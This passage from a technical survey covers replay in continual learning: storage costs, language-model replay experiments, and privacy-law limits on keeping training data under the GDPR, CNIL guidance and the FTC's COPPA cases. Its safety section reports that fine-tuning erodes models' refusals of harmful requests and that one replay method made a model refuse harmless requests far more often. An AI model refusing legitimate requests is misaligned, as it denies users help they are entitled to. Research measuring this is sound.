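At 2 cents a month, the price of one training run would pay for storing CLEAR for more than 400 years, though elsewhere in the paper they put the storage at up to 6 cents. Cho and colleagues make the same point with Amazon's prices: over $30 an hour for a machine with eight GPUs, and less than $25 a month for a terabyte of storage. On these figures, deleting images to save on storage makes little sense if it lowers accuracy or requires a more expensive training method.

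The last row of the table is less favourable to this argument. The dataset is large and Prabhu and colleagues deliberately kept the training short, so four months of storage would cost more than the training run. Storage costs also recur and grow as data accumulates. The prices cover only disk space, not the work of securing the data or of finding and deleting records when the law requires it.

Cheap storage is most useful to a learner that doesn't have to retrain on everything it keeps. In their study without a storage limit, Prabhu, Cai and colleagues stored a short list of features for every image, computed by a fixed pretrained network. To classify a new photograph, their system finds the most similar stored images and takes a majority vote of their labels. Adding an example takes no training, and searching 40 million stored examples takes a few milliseconds. The system was about 20 points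 more accurate on past data than methods that kept training a network. But because the features never change, it can't learn distinctions that the pretrained network misses.

Memory is a constraint on some small devices. A sensor's microcontroller may have only a few hundred kilobytes of working memory, and 100 uncompressed CIFAR-100 images take up about 300 kilobytes. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues accept that storage can also be a practical limit for robots that work offline. Smartphones have much more space, and they consider computation the tighter limit there. They estimate that enough flash memory to store CLOC cost about $70 in 2022, while training on it was not feasible on a phone. Phones can handle smaller training jobs, as Pellegrini and colleagues showed by running latent replay on one. But the $70 is per phone, so a manufacturer that wanted a million phones to store that much would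 need $70 million worth of memory, whereas a company that keeps the data in the cloud pays for one copy.

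## Experiments with language models

Computation limits how much old text companies can replay when they train language models, because each old passage either displaces a new one or lengthens the training run. Storage is rarely the limit, since these companies usually still have their old training text. People who fine-tune a model that someone else trained usually need a substitute for the original training data, because most developers who release a model's weights keep that data secret.

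### The replay fraction

A language model is pretrained on a huge collection of general text, where it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers may later continue pretraining on another large collection, or fine-tune the model on a much smaller one for a particular purpose. Replay mixes text from the same source as the earlier training data into either of these later stages. This text can be new to the model. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) draw fresh samples because general web text is so plentiful.

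Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, describe the mixture with a single number $p$, the probability that a training example comes from the old data. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=(1-p)\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+p\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

Dividing the loss by $1-p$ gives the old data a weight of $p/(1-p)$, which corresponds to $\lambda$ in the replay loss for images. Chaudhry and colleagues' equal batches of old and new images correspond to $p=50\%$, but many experiments with language models use a much smaller $p$.

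Suppose a developer has 100 billion new tokens and wants 5% replay, meaning that 5% of the training tokens come from old data. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, keep the total fixed, so the model trains on 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones. A developer who wants to use all the new text must train on $100/(1-0.05)\approx 105.3$ billion tokens, of which 5.3 billion are old. If the replay fraction is $p$, using all the new text makes the run $1/(1-p)$ times as long, so 50% replay doubles it.

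### Early results

OpenAI used replay in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained on people's preferences between answers. Training this way with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, can lower a model's scores on public language benchmarks. To counter this, OpenAI's PPO-ptx adds the pretraining loss, multiplied by a coefficient $\gamma$, to the objective. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that PPO-ptx with $\gamma=0$ is ordinary PPO. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the answers of a PPO-ptx model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This result is weak evidence about replay, because models trained with plain PPO also clearly beat GPT-3.

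Ibrahim and colleagues tested replay on a much larger scale. They first trained models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mainly English collection. They then trained them on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, or about 200 billion tokens of German web text. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a small value by the end of pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues raised it again and then gradually lowered it. This helped the models learn the new text but made them forget more of the old text. Replay offset the extra forgetting.

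With 5% replay for the English update and 25% for the German one, models with 405 million parameters performed about as well on average as models trained from scratch on both collections. A model with 10 billion parameters also matched retraining on the English update, the only one tested at that size. Measured in tokens, the English update took about half the computation of retraining and the German one about 40%. The replayed text was the start of the old training data, in its original order, and reshuffling it made no noticeable difference in preliminary tests.

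Some developers have replayed larger fractions of old data. Ibrahim and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which used 30% replay when it trained a general model on 6 trillion more tokens to improve its programming, and the developers of Zamba, who used 60% replay in a final training stage of 50 billion tokens. Both models kept most of their earlier abilities, but without runs at lower fractions, it is hard to tell how much of that replay they needed.

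*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models still benefit from replay in continued pretraining. The same experiments combined replay with Reptile, which periodically moves the weights only part of the way towards their newly trained values. This favours updates whose gradients agree across batches, which GSS also tries to achieve by choosing examples. The combination improved retention and learning with almost no extra computation.

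### What 1% replay achieves

Fine-tuning involves much less new text, so it may need less replay. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on 12 kinds of text. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the replay fraction from 0 to 5%, for 1,500 runs in all. They stopped each run where the loss on unseen text from the new domain was lowest, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on general text. The following formula predicted the final loss on general text with an average error of about 0.5%:

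$$L_{\text{after}}=L_{\text{before}}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning tokens, $p$ is the fraction of replayed data, and the other letters are constants fitted to each domain. Forgetting increases with the amount of new text and decreases with model size. Replay reduces forgetting as much as multiplying the model's size by $1+Bp$. For arXiv papers, $B$ is 544, so 1% replay has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times larger.

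Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting, but their formula suggests that this is true only for some kinds of text. The table gives the formula's middle term, the part of the rise in loss that replay can reduce, for the smallest model and 30 million tokens of new text. The figures are approximate because the published constants are rounded.

| Fine-tuning text | No replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
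|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 1.76 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| arXiv papers | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| GitHub code | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Replaying 1% removes almost all of this forgetting for mathematics, three quarters for arXiv papers and only half for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text and caused little forgetting to begin with. The constant $E$ adds another 0.05 or 0.06 in nearly every domain, however much the model replays. Bethune and colleagues attribute this addition to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining. For the largest model, the formula predicts about a thirteenth as much forgetting on mathematics and arXiv papers.

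Replay uses very little old text. One run reached its best point after 1,800 steps, each on 32 passages of 1,024 tokens. At 1% replay, that comes to about 600,000 old tokens, whereas the smallest model had pretrained on billions. When Bethune and colleagues limited the old text to as little as 32,000 tokens, short fine-tuning runs still worked well. Longer runs repeated the same passages so often that the model overfitted them and its loss on other general text rose, much as image networks overfit small buffers.

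### Keeping particular facts

Average loss on general text may barely change when a model forgets a rare fact. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested models' knowledge of facts directly, using invented biographies of 120,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, major and employer. Models such as Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) first trained on the biographies of 100,000 of these people, then on those of the other 20,000. Without replay, they learned the new facts quickly and forgot the old ones.

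Penalising changes to important weights slowed the forgetting at first, but the model eventually forgot as much as it did without the penalty. When replayed text made up 10% of the training text, the model retained a substantial share of the old facts. Replaying one biography of every person preserved more than replaying two biographies of half the people, with about the same amount of text.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a mathematical analysis of a one-layer model. In this model, training without replay converges to predictions that depend only on the new text. Replay changes those final predictions, while a penalty on the weights changes only how fast the model reaches them. A penalty normally does change the best solution, so Wang and colleagues also assume that each piece of knowledge depends partly on weights that the penalty treats as unimportant and leaves almost free to change.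 Their experiment fits this account, but they tested only one such penalty.

### When replay helps the new task

Kotha and Liang found that replay can improve performance on the new task itself. This is surprising because replay normally takes up training steps that could be used for new data. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, of which only 4 million were distinct tokens from the target domain, which was mathematics, code or instruction following. They added general web text to the target text in the last stage and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same.

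Data efficiency here measures the gain from replay. A figure of 2 means that training without replay would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best replay fraction gave a data efficiency of 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. In "mid-training", where pretraining and the last stage share one continuous learning-rate schedule, the figures for the same three tasks were 2.06, 1.85 and 1.53.

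The benefit also appeared in Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned one to navigate websites, adding general instruction-following examples improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%, from 32.9% without replay. These examples helped more than demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset. In a test with 200 million tokens of Basque, replay improved accuracy on a reasoning benchmark by up to 2%. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay reduces overfitting to a small dataset and slightly dampens a brief instability at the start of fine-tuning. Replay did not help, and sometimes did harm, when most of the target data had already appeared in pretraining.

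Replay in the last stage can't fully replace early exposure to the target data. In the mid-training tests, moving some of the instruction-following data into the earlier stage raised data efficiency from 2.06 to 4.80, though the same change brought no gain for code. Early exposure also helped in experiments with symbolic music, which used models with a billion parameters. A model whose pretraining had included a little of the music ended fine-tuning with a lower loss on it than a model trained on it only in fine-tuning, at replay fractions of 0, 10% and 20%. Replay of 10% helped the second model, but its loss was still well above that of the first model with no replay. However, a dataset of a few million tokens can repeat so often during a long pretraining run that the model overfits it. Early exposure also requires control over pretraining, which most people who fine-tune a model don't have.

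### Public text and the KL penalty

Someone who can't obtain the original training data can replay similar public text. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues tested this in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, in place of Qwen's unpublished training data. Each model learned one of five tasks, such as writing headlines, from 1,000 examples. They trained the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, here less than 0.5% of the model's size.

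They combined replay with a KL penalty, which discourages changes in the model's predictions. For a given context, let $\pi(v)$ be the probability that the original model gives to $v$ as the next token, and $q(v)$ the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_v \pi(v)\ln\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' next-word probabilities is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the original model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is then about 0.085. Training multiplies the divergence by a coefficient and adds the result to the loss on the new task. Riemer and colleagues swap the two models in the formula and apply the penalty to the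 fine-tuning examples.

The table gives their results, averaged over the four model sizes. Forgetting is the drop in average score on six general benchmarks, and gain is the improvement in a measure of how closely answers match the reference.

| Replayed examples per new example | KL coefficient | Forgetting | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
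| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Replaying public text alone reduced forgetting about threefold, with almost no loss of performance on the new task. Adding a weak KL penalty and more replay made the reduction more than sevenfold. A stronger penalty almost eliminated forgetting even without replay, but the model also learned less. These replay fractions are very high for continued pretraining, since one replayed example per new one means half the examples are old, but with only 1,000 new examples the extra computation is small.

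Without protection, the larger models forgot more. The 14-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 68.3 to 47.4, slightly below that of the smallest model before fine-tuning. Bethune and colleagues found that larger models forgot less, but the two experiments differ in many ways. They updated all the weights, stopped each run at its best point and measured loss on general text. Riemer and colleagues used LoRA and scored answers on benchmarks, where a model can lose points by adopting the style of its new task even if it still has the knowledge.

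### Replaying the model's own output

A language model can also generate its own replay data, whereas replay with images usually requires a separate generator. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) sample text from a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. They then apply the KL penalty on this text to keep the fine-tuned model's predictions close to those of the frozen copy. Dark experience replay similarly keeps a model's outputs close to stored logits.

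The alternative is ordinary next-token training on the generated text, which has the same gradient as the KL penalty on average but with more noise. In the example above, the sampled text might continue with the word that had a probability of 0.2. Next-token training would then push up only that word's probability, while the KL penalty uses all three probabilities.

In a small demonstration, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million parameters on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but it forgot nothing with self-generated replay. They also pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on educational web text and fine-tuned it on mathematics. With the KL penalty, self-generated text prevented forgetting about as well as the real pretraining data. In other tests, replay let them fine-tune faster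 by using a high learning rate, without the forgetting that such a rate usually causes.

Chat models are harder to sample from, because they have learned to answer requests rather than write them. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the special marker that begins a training document. The model produced text resembling pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. They then fine-tuned the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three general benchmarks, whether they used this text or public data from another model's training.

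Next-token training on the public data caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that it forces the model to learn an unfamiliar mix of text, while the KL penalty only trains it to preserve its existing predictions. Riemer and colleagues, however, had found that next-token training on public text helped considerably. Their unprotected models had deteriorated badly, so even an imperfect substitute may have had more room to help. The KL penalty worked in both experiments, which favours using it when the original data is unavailable.

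Self-generated replay fails when the model has no spare capacity. Estimates put a language model's capacity at about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can store roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Any improvement in Spanish made its English worse, and changing the strength of the penalty only changed how much English it lost for a given gain in Spanish. A model of the same size pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish while keeping its English. Most of these experiments used very small models, but the problem could affect larger ones, since some developers train compact models on tens of thousands of tokens per parameter.

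Generated text may also leave out much of what the model knows. Riemer and colleagues tried self-generated replay, but the text wasn't varied enough to make a meaningful difference. Wang and colleagues saw the same weakness with their biographies. They compared three ways of prompting the old model to write replay text: random snippets of the new data, an earlier method called LAMOL that uses special tokens, and their own method, STOC. STOC picks the snippets of new text that receive the most attention inside the model, on the theory that these carry the most specific information. The figures are the percentage of old facts for which Pythia-160M still got the first token of the answer right.

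| Prompts for the old model | 50% replay | 20% replay | 10% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random snippets | 19.0 | 16.6 | 11.0 |
| LAMOL | 21.0 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| STOC | 55.9 | 49.8 | 22.0 |

Before the new training, models of this kind scored about 95%. STOC helps a lot, but even when replay made up half the training text, the model lost over a third of the old facts. A few thousand samples can represent the general character of the training text, which may be why Marek and colleagues saw so little forgetting on broad measures, but they are unlikely to mention each of 100,000 people. Samples that do mention real people raise a separate problem, because a model can reproduce personal data it has memorised.

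### Replay and safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data is harmless. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summarisation and science questions, one after another. Without replay, both models complied with more harmful requests after the three tasks than before, in tests covering all six task orders.

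For replay, they added the same 500 examples to each task's 5,000, so replay examples made up 9% of the mix. Of the 500, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. One version trained the model directly on these answers. The other trained it to match the original model's logits on the same examples, as in dark experience replay. The table gives the average change for Mistral relative to the original model, in percentage points.

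| Replay method | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the supplied answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| Matching the original logits | −5.4 | +5.1 |

Training on the supplied answers made Mistral much less likely to help with harmful requests, but also much more likely to refuse harmless ones that sounded dangerous. That is closer to a new round of safety training than to preserving the old one. Matching the logits kept the model near its original behaviour, including any faults. The two methods differed in the same way on Llama. Combining them left scores on the three new tasks about the same, but refusals of harmless requests could still rise, depending on the model and the test, and a developer who checked only the task scores would have missed this. The experiment used a single buffer size, so it doesn't show how few examples would be enough.

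*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a practical use of replay. The British company Locai Labs built Jupiter-N, a model with 120 billion parameters, from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. It wanted to teach the model Welsh and British culture and improve its use of the command line. NVIDIA publishes Nemotron's training data, so Locai could replay some of it directly. The replay data also included chat answers and reasoning traces that the original model generated. Replay made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the command-line examples are very long.

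Jupiter-N scored 94.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 93.6% for the original model. On AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks, the rate of harmful completion fell from 78.6% to 73.4% without step-by-step reasoning and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it. Drayson credits replay with preventing forgetting, but the report includes no run of the full model trained without replay. The replayed data consisted of general chat, instructions and reasoning, with no set devoted to safety. The model's safety might have survived without replay, since Locai used LoRA with a low learning rate for a single pass through the data.

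Locai compared training with and without generated replay in trial runs on a related model with 4 billion parameters. The original model scored 88.7% on following instructions, compared with 86.1% after training without replay and 88.2% with it. The mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. Locai also changed other training settings between these runs and didn't report safety scores for them.

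## Legal texts, regulators and enforcement

Researchers usually state the limit on stored data as a number of examples, but privacy law sets no such number. Whether an organisation may keep 2,000 old photographs of people depends on why it collected them, whether it still needs them, how long it has had them and whether anyone in them has asked for deletion.

### The GDPR's rules on keeping data

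The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. It counts storage as processing, so it applies to a buffer of personal data even while nobody is training on it. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

Under purpose limitation (Article 5(1)(b)), an organisation must collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes, and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Suppose users uploaded photographs to share with friends, and the company now wants to replay them in training. Unless the users consent or a specific law allows it, the company must check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists what it has to consider: the link between the two purposes, the context in which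 it got the photographs, how sensitive they are, what the new use could mean for the users, and safeguards such as encryption. Replay can raise this question more than once, because a buffer outlasts the training run for which the company collected the data, and a later version of the model may do something that the original purpose didn't include.

Data minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)) limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*, an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. A company that keeps a buffer of past examples therefore has to consider methods that store none. The buffer is hard to call necessary if one of these methods works about as well for the company's model, but the company has a much better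 case if the best of them loses 20 points of accuracy.

The GDPR does not specify how much accuracy a model must gain to justify storing a given amount of personal data, but measurements like those of Cho and colleagues could serve as evidence. Each increase in their buffer improved accuracy less than the one before, so if the images showed people, the last ones added would be far harder to justify than the first.

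Under the storage limitation principle (Article 5(1)(e)), an organisation may keep data in a form that permits identification for no longer than its purposes require. After that, it must delete the data or make the people in it unidentifiable. When it collects data from people, it must tell them the storage period or the criteria for setting it. It must also be able to demonstrate that it follows all these principles. According to the law firm CMS, organisations also have to review their data regularly and set time limits for erasure, and failures have led to fines, some of them substantial.

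Article 17 requires an organisation to erase personal data without undue delay if any of six grounds applies. For example, it must erase data that it no longer needs or has processed unlawfully, and data it processed with a person's consent if the person withdraws that consent and no other legal ground applies. A company must erase data it no longer needs even if nobody asks, but it can refuse some requests. If it still needs a photograph and relies on its own legitimate interest to process it, the person pictured can object for reasons connected with their particular situation, and the company may refuse if it has overriding legitimate grounds.

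The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for scientific research. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose, and may store it for longer if they process it solely for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest. They may also refuse requests to erase data if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. But Article 89(1) requires safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, and researchers must use data that doesn't identify anyone if that would serve their purpose.

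A university group that compares replay methods could probably rely on these terms. A company that replays customers' data to improve a product would struggle to meet the "solely" condition. Even for researchers, the exception gives little reason to refuse an individual request, since removing one person's images from a buffer of 2,000 would rarely seriously harm the research.

### The CNIL's guidance on training data

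The CNIL, France's data protection authority, has published guidance on how it applies these rules to AI. The guidance covers stored training data in some detail, including data for systems that learn continuously. Courts and other national authorities could disagree with it.

The CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) distinguishes between developing a system and maintaining it. During development, a company may keep its training data for a period it has set and justified in advance. Once staff no longer need the data for their daily development work, the company should in principle delete it.

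A company may keep some of its training data for maintenance, which includes checking the system's performance and improving it later. It has to select only the data that is strictly necessary, pseudonymise it where possible (for example by blurring images), and store it apart from the working training data, with restricted access. It can keep this data for a few months to several years, depending on the risk to people. To use the data for improvement, the company also needs a legal basis and has to inform the people concerned.

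A replay buffer fits this description well, since it is a selected subset that the company sets aside and reuses when the model needs an update. But continual learning has no last update. The CNIL rules out using new development or maintenance cycles to extend retention indefinitely, so a company can't keep the same photographs forever just because it always expects another update.

Long retention is easiest to justify when a drop in performance could seriously harm people, or when a company needs old data to audit a system for bias. Even then, the CNIL accepts prolonged storage only if more general information, such as statistics on the data's distribution, would not achieve a similar result. Some continual learning methods keep only the average features of each class, so a company might have to explain why those averages aren't enough.

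The CNIL lists dataset pruning among the ways to select relevant data. Pruning removes examples that contribute little to training, and a coreset algorithm is one way to do it. A company must delete data that turns out to be irrelevant, so selection counts as minimisation only if the company discards what it didn't select. Storing every image and choosing a few for each training batch, a practice Prabhu and colleagues studied, saves computation but doesn't reduce the amount of personal data held.

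The amount of data that counts as necessary can also shrink over time. The CNIL expects companies to review their datasets regularly and to follow research on techniques that need less data. A better selection method could therefore weaken a company's case for a large buffer, although careful selection has produced only modest gains in most benchmarks.

When storing data is problematic, for example because it is sensitive, a company can minimise what it stores by keeping only the extracted features and deleting the source. Latent replay and REMIND already work this way. But features of a person's photograph are not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to reconstruct part of the image from them, so the company may still need a retention period and a way to handle erasure requests. Retention periods apply to every copy of the data, on any medium. If an engineer copies 2,000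 images into a buffer, the original deadline applies to the copies too, unless the company has justified a new one.

The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025) is fairly permissive about dataset size and retention periods. Minimisation does not rule out very large training datasets, and a company can extend retention if it has good reasons and adequate security. The CNIL was thinking particularly of databases that required a large scientific and financial investment, some of which become standards in a research field.

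### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws to lower companies' compliance costs. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

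The package's changes to the GDPR are not yet law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, after which Parliament, the Council and the Commission will negotiate a final text. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

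A new Article 88bis is the most important provision for training. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that it would expressly allow organisations to process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, when they develop or operate AI. Many developers already rely on this basis, but lawyers have disputed whether they may. People would keep their right to object.

Stricter terms would apply to special categories of data, such as health data. Such data could remain in training data only incidentally, and a company that found it would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. A company could hardly use this alternative for a buffer, since stored examples are easy to delete.

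Under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would also not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. That recipient could presumably keep the data in a buffer without following the GDPR's time limits, while the original holder, who can still identify the people, could not.

The Omnibus would make it easier to establish a legal basis for a buffer. But none of the changes Cornelißen describes alters storage limitation, so a company would still need a retention period and a reason for keeping each kind of data.

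The privacy organisation noyb objects to Article 88bis because it considers the article a general permission. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that companies' commercial interests would automatically override people's rights, even for messages written decades ago and for people who were never customers of an AI company. It also argues that the safeguards in the text add nothing, because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures already apply to all processing.

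noyb seems right about the safeguards. Its claim that companies would automatically win is less certain, since Cornelißen reads the text as preserving the existing test, which weighs a company's interest against those of the people concerned. The point about old data is the most important for replay. Storage limitation depends on purpose, so if the law recognises AI training as a legitimate reason to process almost any data, companies will find it easier to argue that they still need what they collected long ago. The wording of storage limitation could then stay the same while retention periods grow.

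### The Alexa case and US rules on children's data

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice brought a complaint against Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon had kept recordings partly to improve its models. Under US rules on children's online privacy, known as COPPA, a service for children under 13 may keep their personal information only as long as reasonably necessary.

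According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. Even then, it failed to delete the written transcripts from all its databases. The FTC reports that Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to voice commands, to let parents review them, and to improve speech recognition.

The last reason has some technical merit. Children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults', so a system trained mostly on adults probably understands children less well. Machine-learning researchers make the same argument for reserving buffer slots for rare classes. The FTC saw the value of the recordings as evidence that Amazon had benefited at the expense of children's privacy.

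Amazon settled and agreed to pay a civil penalty of $25 million, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. According to the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon also had to delete child profiles that nobody had used for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them. The order bars Amazon from creating or improving any data product with voice or location data that is subject to a deletion request. It doesn't ban all training on children's voices, but Amazon can't keep a recording it should have deleted just because the recording is useful for training.

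Amazon was not the only company to face such charges. Bedoya (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, lists four other settlements since 2022 over the indefinite retention of children's data:

- Kurbo and WW International, over a weight-management app;
- Edmodo, an education platform that collected data from more than 600,000 children in 2020 alone;
- Microsoft, over data from children who had started to create an Xbox account but never finished;
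- NGL Labs, over an anonymous messaging app.

The Kurbo settlement went further than Amazon's, because it obliged the companies to destroy any algorithms they had derived from the data.

Since 2013, COPPA has limited retention to what is reasonably necessary. Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, complained that many companies had claimed it was reasonably necessary to keep children's data forever. The FTC's current text, in the eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, prohibits indefinite retention. An operator may keep a child's information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it collected it. The operator must also publish, in its online privacy notice, a written policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it.

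The amendments to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) took effect on 23 June 2025, with a compliance deadline of 22 April 2026 for most of them, including those on retention. A company with children's recordings in a buffer must therefore already have a deletion timeframe for them. According to the Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025), the amendments also generally require an operator to get separate permission from a parent before passing a child's data to another company for AI training.

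### Does a small buffer satisfy privacy law?

Prabhu and colleagues reject privacy as a reason to keep the memory buffer small. They consider a rule that makes data inaccessible after a certain period, typically a few months, and argue that every benchmark with a memory buffer already violates it. They write that if some data must be removed, the learning algorithm should not decide which.

Verwimp and colleagues also think that privacy is often irrelevant in practice as a reason to store little data, but their reason is that deleting examples from a training set does not solve the privacy problem. Someone may still be able to recover the examples from the trained model. A ruling to remove data might then force a company to retrain from scratch, which would make continual learning unnecessary. Prabhu and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that privacy may even require forgetting.

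Whether these arguments succeed depends on which duty to delete is at issue.

| Duty | When it applies | Can a small buffer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | The purpose has ended, the retention period has expired or the collection was unlawful | No, whatever its size |
| Keep less | Always, under data minimisation | Yes, if the company needs the examples and deletes the rest |
| Delete on request | A person withdraws consent or makes a valid objection | Yes, if the company can find and remove that person's examples |

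Prabhu and colleagues are right when a company has a duty to delete everything. If it must delete a dataset of 50,000 photographs by the end of June, it breaks the rule by still keeping 2,000 of them in a buffer in July. Selecting different photographs or keeping fewer of them would still break the rule.

Their argument doesn't work against data minimisation, which requires a company to decide what data it needs but lets it use an algorithm to do so. The CNIL recommends tools for this. But minimisation doesn't favour the very small buffers common in research. A company may keep 20,000 examples if it can show that it needs them to keep a safety system reliable, but it may not keep 2,000 if 200 would be enough.

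The selection algorithm must not decide whether a company deletes data on request. If a person has a valid claim to erasure, the company has to remove their photograph even if herding, a selection method, ranked it first. But a company can combine automatic selection with a search-and-delete function, so keeping a buffer of past data doesn't in itself violate this duty.

The argument from recovery shows that deleting stored data may not be enough, but it does not show that a company is allowed to keep the data, so it supports less than Verwimp and colleagues conclude. The complaint against Amazon concerned retention itself, and the government did not have to show that anyone could extract a child's voice from Alexa's models. Raw recordings also carry risks that a model may not, such as access by employees who do not need them, which the FTC mentions in its account of the case.

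Still, Verwimp and colleagues have a point about practice, because the law may allow a company with a valid legal basis and a justified retention period to store far more data than benchmarks do. Keeping more data can even help when people also have a right to be erased from the model. The CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) treats retraining without the person's data as one way to comply, but a company can do this only if it still has the training data. A company that kept only a buffer holds less personal data but can no longer retrain its model this way.

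### An example: 2,000 stored faces

Suppose a French company makes cameras that focus automatically on faces. It trained its face detector on 50,000 photographs, five from each of 10,000 volunteers. Then an epidemic leads many people to wear masks, and the detector often misses their faces. (The CNIL uses this as an example of a sudden change in data.) The company wants to train the detector on masked faces without making it forget bare ones, so it plans to keep 2,000 of the old photographs for replay.

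The company first needs a purpose. Under the CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), a developer that knows what its system will do can use that as the purpose, which here is to train and update a face detector for camera autofocus. "The development and improvement of an AI system" would be too broad. If the company had told the volunteers only about the first version of the detector, it would have to check whether later updates were compatible with that purpose, which they probably would be because the use is the same. Using photographs from employees' entry badges would be much harder to justify, since employees would not expect their employer to use them for a commercial camera.

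The purpose also determines how strict the rules are. A detector finds a face without establishing whose it is. Under Article 4(14), a facial image becomes biometric data only when technical processing allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to identify people, with exceptions such as explicit consent. If the company later wanted its cameras to recognise their owners, training on the same 2,000 photographs would probably fall under Article 9.

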